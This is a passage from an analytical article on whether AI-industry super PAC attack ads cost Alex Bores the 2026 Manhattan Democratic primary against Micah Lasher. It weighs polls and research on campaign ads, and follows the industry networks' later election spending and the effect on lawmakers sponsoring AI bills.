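A shift of just over two points from Bores to Lasher would have produced Lasher's margin, so the ads would not have needed to persuade many people. They were also well aimed, since several tied Bores to Palantir and ICE in a district full of Democrats who detested ICE. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google, Facebook and Twitter, told Politico early in the year that becoming a target had lifted Bores above the field. But he thought the attention would be a net negative if the network spent $2 million on ads and Bores lost. The network spent four times that, and Bores lost. NOTUS counted the result among the network's first victories in a competitive election.

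The polls do not show the damage, however. Think Big spent about $5 million, more than half of its total, between Emerson's poll and the primary. Over those five weeks Lasher gained 17 points and Bores gained 15, mostly from undecided voters. If the ads had driven many voters away from Bores, the undecided voters should have gone to Lasher by a much wider margin.

That does not rule out a smaller effect. The even larger sums spent for Bores in the same weeks may have offset some of the harm, and a poll with a margin of error of nearly five points could easily miss a loss of two or three.

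### Whether the ads made him a contender

Many people involved in the race thought the attacks had helped Bores. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before AI companies made him a target. Representative Pat Ryan, who had endorsed Bores, told Politico that the spending was "10x backfiring". Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the group attacking Bores was "in cahoots with him". Coffey's view deserves more weight than Ryan's because Coffey wanted Bores to lose, although Lasher's side also had reason to suggest that Bores owed his standing to publicity.

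Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, made the strongest claim, telling Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin did not cite a poll. GQR's figure of 11% is close to single digits, but it dates from February, three months after the network named Bores and after Think Big had spent more than $1 million. Publicity about the attacks had not made him a contender by then.

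Hart's March survey somewhat supports the idea that Bores mainly needed to become better known. Among voters familiar with all four major candidates, he led Lasher 38% to 24%, while among all voters he had 19%. But people who recognised all four names three months before a primary were probably following politics closely, and others might not have reacted to Bores the same way.

The best evidence against Calvin's account is Lasher's rise. GQR's February poll had both men at 11%. Bores then gained 24 points and Lasher gained 28, though neither AI network campaigned against Lasher. Well-funded candidates in a crowded race for an open seat gain support as voters start to pay attention, so Bores would probably have risen a good deal even without the ads.

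A more convincing argument is that the attacks helped Bores by leading rival groups to buy ads for him, more than by turning voters against his attackers. Several of the super PACs supporting Bores entered the race to answer Think Big, and by the end they and their allies had spent about $19 million. Without the attacks, much of that money would probably have gone elsewhere.

### Lasher's other advantages

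Lasher had strengths unrelated to AI. Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat after more than 30 years in the House, endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Governor Hochul and Bloomberg also endorsed him. He represented part of the Upper West Side, which people in New York politics regard as more powerful than Bores's side of Central Park. In 2022 Nadler had used the same base to beat Carolyn Maloney, a long-serving Upper East Side congresswoman, after redistricting put them in one district. Rogelberg wrote that observers had expected Lasher to win.

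It is also hard to say that Bores lost because his opponents outspent him, since outside spending was close to even. Outside groups spent about $19.4 million for Bores, compared with about $18.2 million on the other side ($8.15 million from Think Big and $10 million from the super PAC backed by Bloomberg). However, the money for Bores came late, and some of it paid for staff and consultants.

AI may not have mattered much to voters. David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about their concerns, and AI came 29th out of 39 issues, though it had grown in importance faster than any other issue. Yet in an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

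That survey was national, but local evidence is consistent with it. In the AARP poll, 49% of older Democrats in the district chose "threats to democracy" as the most important issue in deciding their vote, compared with 9% who chose prices. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how it would have ranked. The New Yorker talked informally to voters in the district the week before the primary, and Nguyen reported that they were worried about affordability, Israel, Donald Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party. AI regulation also did little to distinguish the two leading candidates, who had both sponsored the RAISE Act.

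Lasher's base and endorsements gave him an early advantage, and would probably have made him a strong favourite against a little-known Bores. The race was still very close in the end, most likely because Bores had far more money and attention than a second-term Assembly member usually gets. Both came partly from the attacks.

### What research on attack ads suggests

Political scientists who test campaign ads in experiments usually find small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential election to about 34,000 people in 59 randomised experiments. In 2020, they reported that seeing an ad changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average, and that attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. In 2007, Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reviewed more than 100 studies of negative campaigning and found no good evidence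 that it wins votes, although people tend to remember attacks.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded in 2018 that campaign contact and advertising have no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a general election, where most people vote for their usual party. But they found signs that campaigns can persuade voters in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters can't use party to choose between them.

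The timing of ads also matters. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where Governor Rick Perry's ads appeared on Texas television. Perry's support rose sharply and then fell back within a week or so. If ads faded as quickly in Manhattan, the January ad about ICE had lost most of its direct effect long before June, and Think Big was right to save most of its money for the end of the campaign.

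In another experiment, in 2013, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from an outside group and told some of them who had paid for it. Those who learned about the donors viewed the attacked candidate more favourably. Bores spent seven months telling voters that Trump megadonors were paying for the ads against him, which may have been his most effective answer.

These findings make it unlikely that the ads turned a comfortable win for Bores into a defeat, but the margin was only four points, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

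Nobody can measure the ads' effect from this one election, because there was no comparison group of similar voters who had not seen them. The whole district gets the same television stations, and no one has reported that Think Big left some buildings or neighbourhoods out of its mailings at random. Other congressional races are not much help as comparisons either, because this was the first in which the two AI networks had fought each other, as Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg.

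Even a perfect experiment could measure only an ad's effect on the people who watched it. It would not measure the effect of the headlines, endorsements and rival super PACs that the attacks brought into the race. Think Big's ads could have lost Bores votes every time they aired, even if the advertising campaign as a whole left him better off.

### How each side described the result

Leading the Future did not celebrate in public. When Axios asked about Bores's loss, Josh Vlasto said the organisation would continue to back candidates who supported a national framework for AI "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin found the lack of celebration remarkable and took it as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible for the loss.

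A simpler explanation is that a victory statement would have led reporters to ask what the network had gained for its $8 million. The winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres.

In his concession speech, Bores said he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI", but that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. By October he was more positive, telling The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A losing candidate has reason to see it that way, but the amount of coverage supports his view.

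Others thought both networks had failed. Kovacevich said that Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and that Public First had missed its chance to boast of electing a champion. The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the outcome a draw. That is reasonable on policy, because the district would have had a sponsor of the RAISE Act in Congress whichever man won. But the contest between the super PACs was closer to a win for Leading the Future, because the candidate it opposed lost and it had spent less than half as much as the groups supporting him.

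### The warning to other lawmakers

The AI industry cannot run an $8 million campaign against every legislator who sponsors an AI bill, but one public defeat may be enough to persuade the others to leave the subject alone. Bores said the network was trying to "intimidate anyone from making this an issue". Kovacevich, who is much more sympathetic to the industry, also thought that super PACs were partly warning other politicians that they will become targets if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input.

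For the warning to work, other legislators have to believe that the bill caused the attack, that the attack cost Bores the seat, and that the same could happen to them. The network addressed the first point by announcing its reason in November 2025. Whether the attack cost him the seat is uncertain. An unnamed person familiar with AI groups' spending told Politico that the network had chosen an easy test: "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." In a field that size, any given candidate will probably lose, and other politicians may not look closely at why.

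The most direct evidence of fear comes from Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives who was running for the state Senate. She belongs to a group of about 20 legislators around the country who work on technology and share drafting advice and news of the industry's latest attacks. "It's terrifying," she told Politico in early 2026. "We're all pretty nervous." But she said the pressure had also made members of the group want to help each other. She did not mention anyone who had dropped a bill, and she spoke months before Bores lost.

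Other sponsors of AI bills have been defiant. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate and won the same week that Bores lost. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he told Axios. His case shows that a politician can resist pressure over AI and win, though the reported pressure on him came from the White House, not an $8 million ad campaign. The New York State Assembly's *Press Releases* page for Bores also lists a joint statement by state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws, so at least some of them were still willing to support the cause publicly.

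Lawmakers have also kept writing bills, so if Leading the Future hoped to stop them from regulating frontier AI, it has failed so far. After the attacks on Bores began, the Illinois legislature passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, and a new bill in New York would let the state set minimum safety standards. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan moved from a draft that would have blocked some state AI rules to a proposal that would leave stronger state rules in place, the opposite of what the network wanted.

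It is harder to tell whether the ads deterred lawmakers from introducing bills. Legislators rarely announce that they have dropped an idea, and those who talk to reporters are probably the braver ones. Nobody has published a count of bills before and after the campaign that compares them with the number expected without it. Public concern about AI was also growing throughout 2026, so the number of bills could have risen even if the ads had frightened some sponsors.

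The advertising might also deter legislators from leading the work on AI bills, even if they still vote for them. Bores led the work on the RAISE Act and became the network's first target, while Lasher co-sponsored it and the network did not target him. A cautious legislator could conclude that supporting an AI bill is safe but being its public face is dangerous. Fewer people would then be willing to draft the bills and argue with the companies over them. No published evidence shows that this has happened, but a count of votes or co-sponsors would not detect it.

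Bores's experience could just as easily encourage other legislators. He was in his second Assembly term when the network attacked him, and super PACs then spent about $19 million supporting him. Kovacevich thought Public First was sending its own signal that politicians who lead on AI regulation can count on its support.

### Where the network spent next

Leading the Future's other spending went mostly to supporting candidates. Alongside its first ad against Bores, it spent more than $700,000 on one for Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running for Congress in Texas. By the eve of the New York primary, it had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races in states from Georgia to Montana and had funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, WYSU reported. Think Big's June filing listed nearly $6.5 million in spending against Bores and about $1 million on Representative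 Ritchie Torres's race in the Bronx. Think Big had also spent $566,000 on Ben McAdams's race in Utah and $358,000 on Representative Joseph Morelle's in upstate New York.

No sponsor of another AI safety law faced anything on the scale of the campaign against Bores. By Sledge's count, the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, $21.3 million of it on his race. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was hard to see another battle like it coming, which weakens the threat to other lawmakers. The new bills make it hard to believe that the network had no need to repeat the attack because the first one had already deterred lawmakers.

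In July, Axios still expected AI groups to expand their role, since Leading the Future had more than $30 million available. But the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny. Sledge found that just 5% of direct spending by all the AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. He suggested that the main story of AI money in 2026 might turn out to be that one New York primary made the industry keep a lower profile.

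The network's super PACs did make one large bet, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Some of that money may have come after Sledge's count, or the ratings he used may not have treated the race as contested. Most of the rest of the network's roughly $10 million in general election spending went to safe seats.

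Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That was a generous reading, since most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed part of their success to anger about data centres. But in a national swing that large, many Republicans would have lost whatever AI groups did.

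The crypto industry, whose methods Leading the Future had copied, did no better. Gil (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* that the two industries' super PACs spent $112 million on the general election, $74.7 million of it on losing efforts. The most important loss for the deterrence theory was in Ohio. Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024 had been the crypto industry's proudest example of what happened to its critics. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). White argued that the industry's influence in Congress had rested largely on lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that lawmakers now had much less to fear.

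Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Legislators considering an AI bill can take some comfort from that, but perhaps not too much. Bores lost in a Democratic primary, where a good year for Democrats does not protect a candidate. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left at the end of the year, more than twice what it had spent against him.
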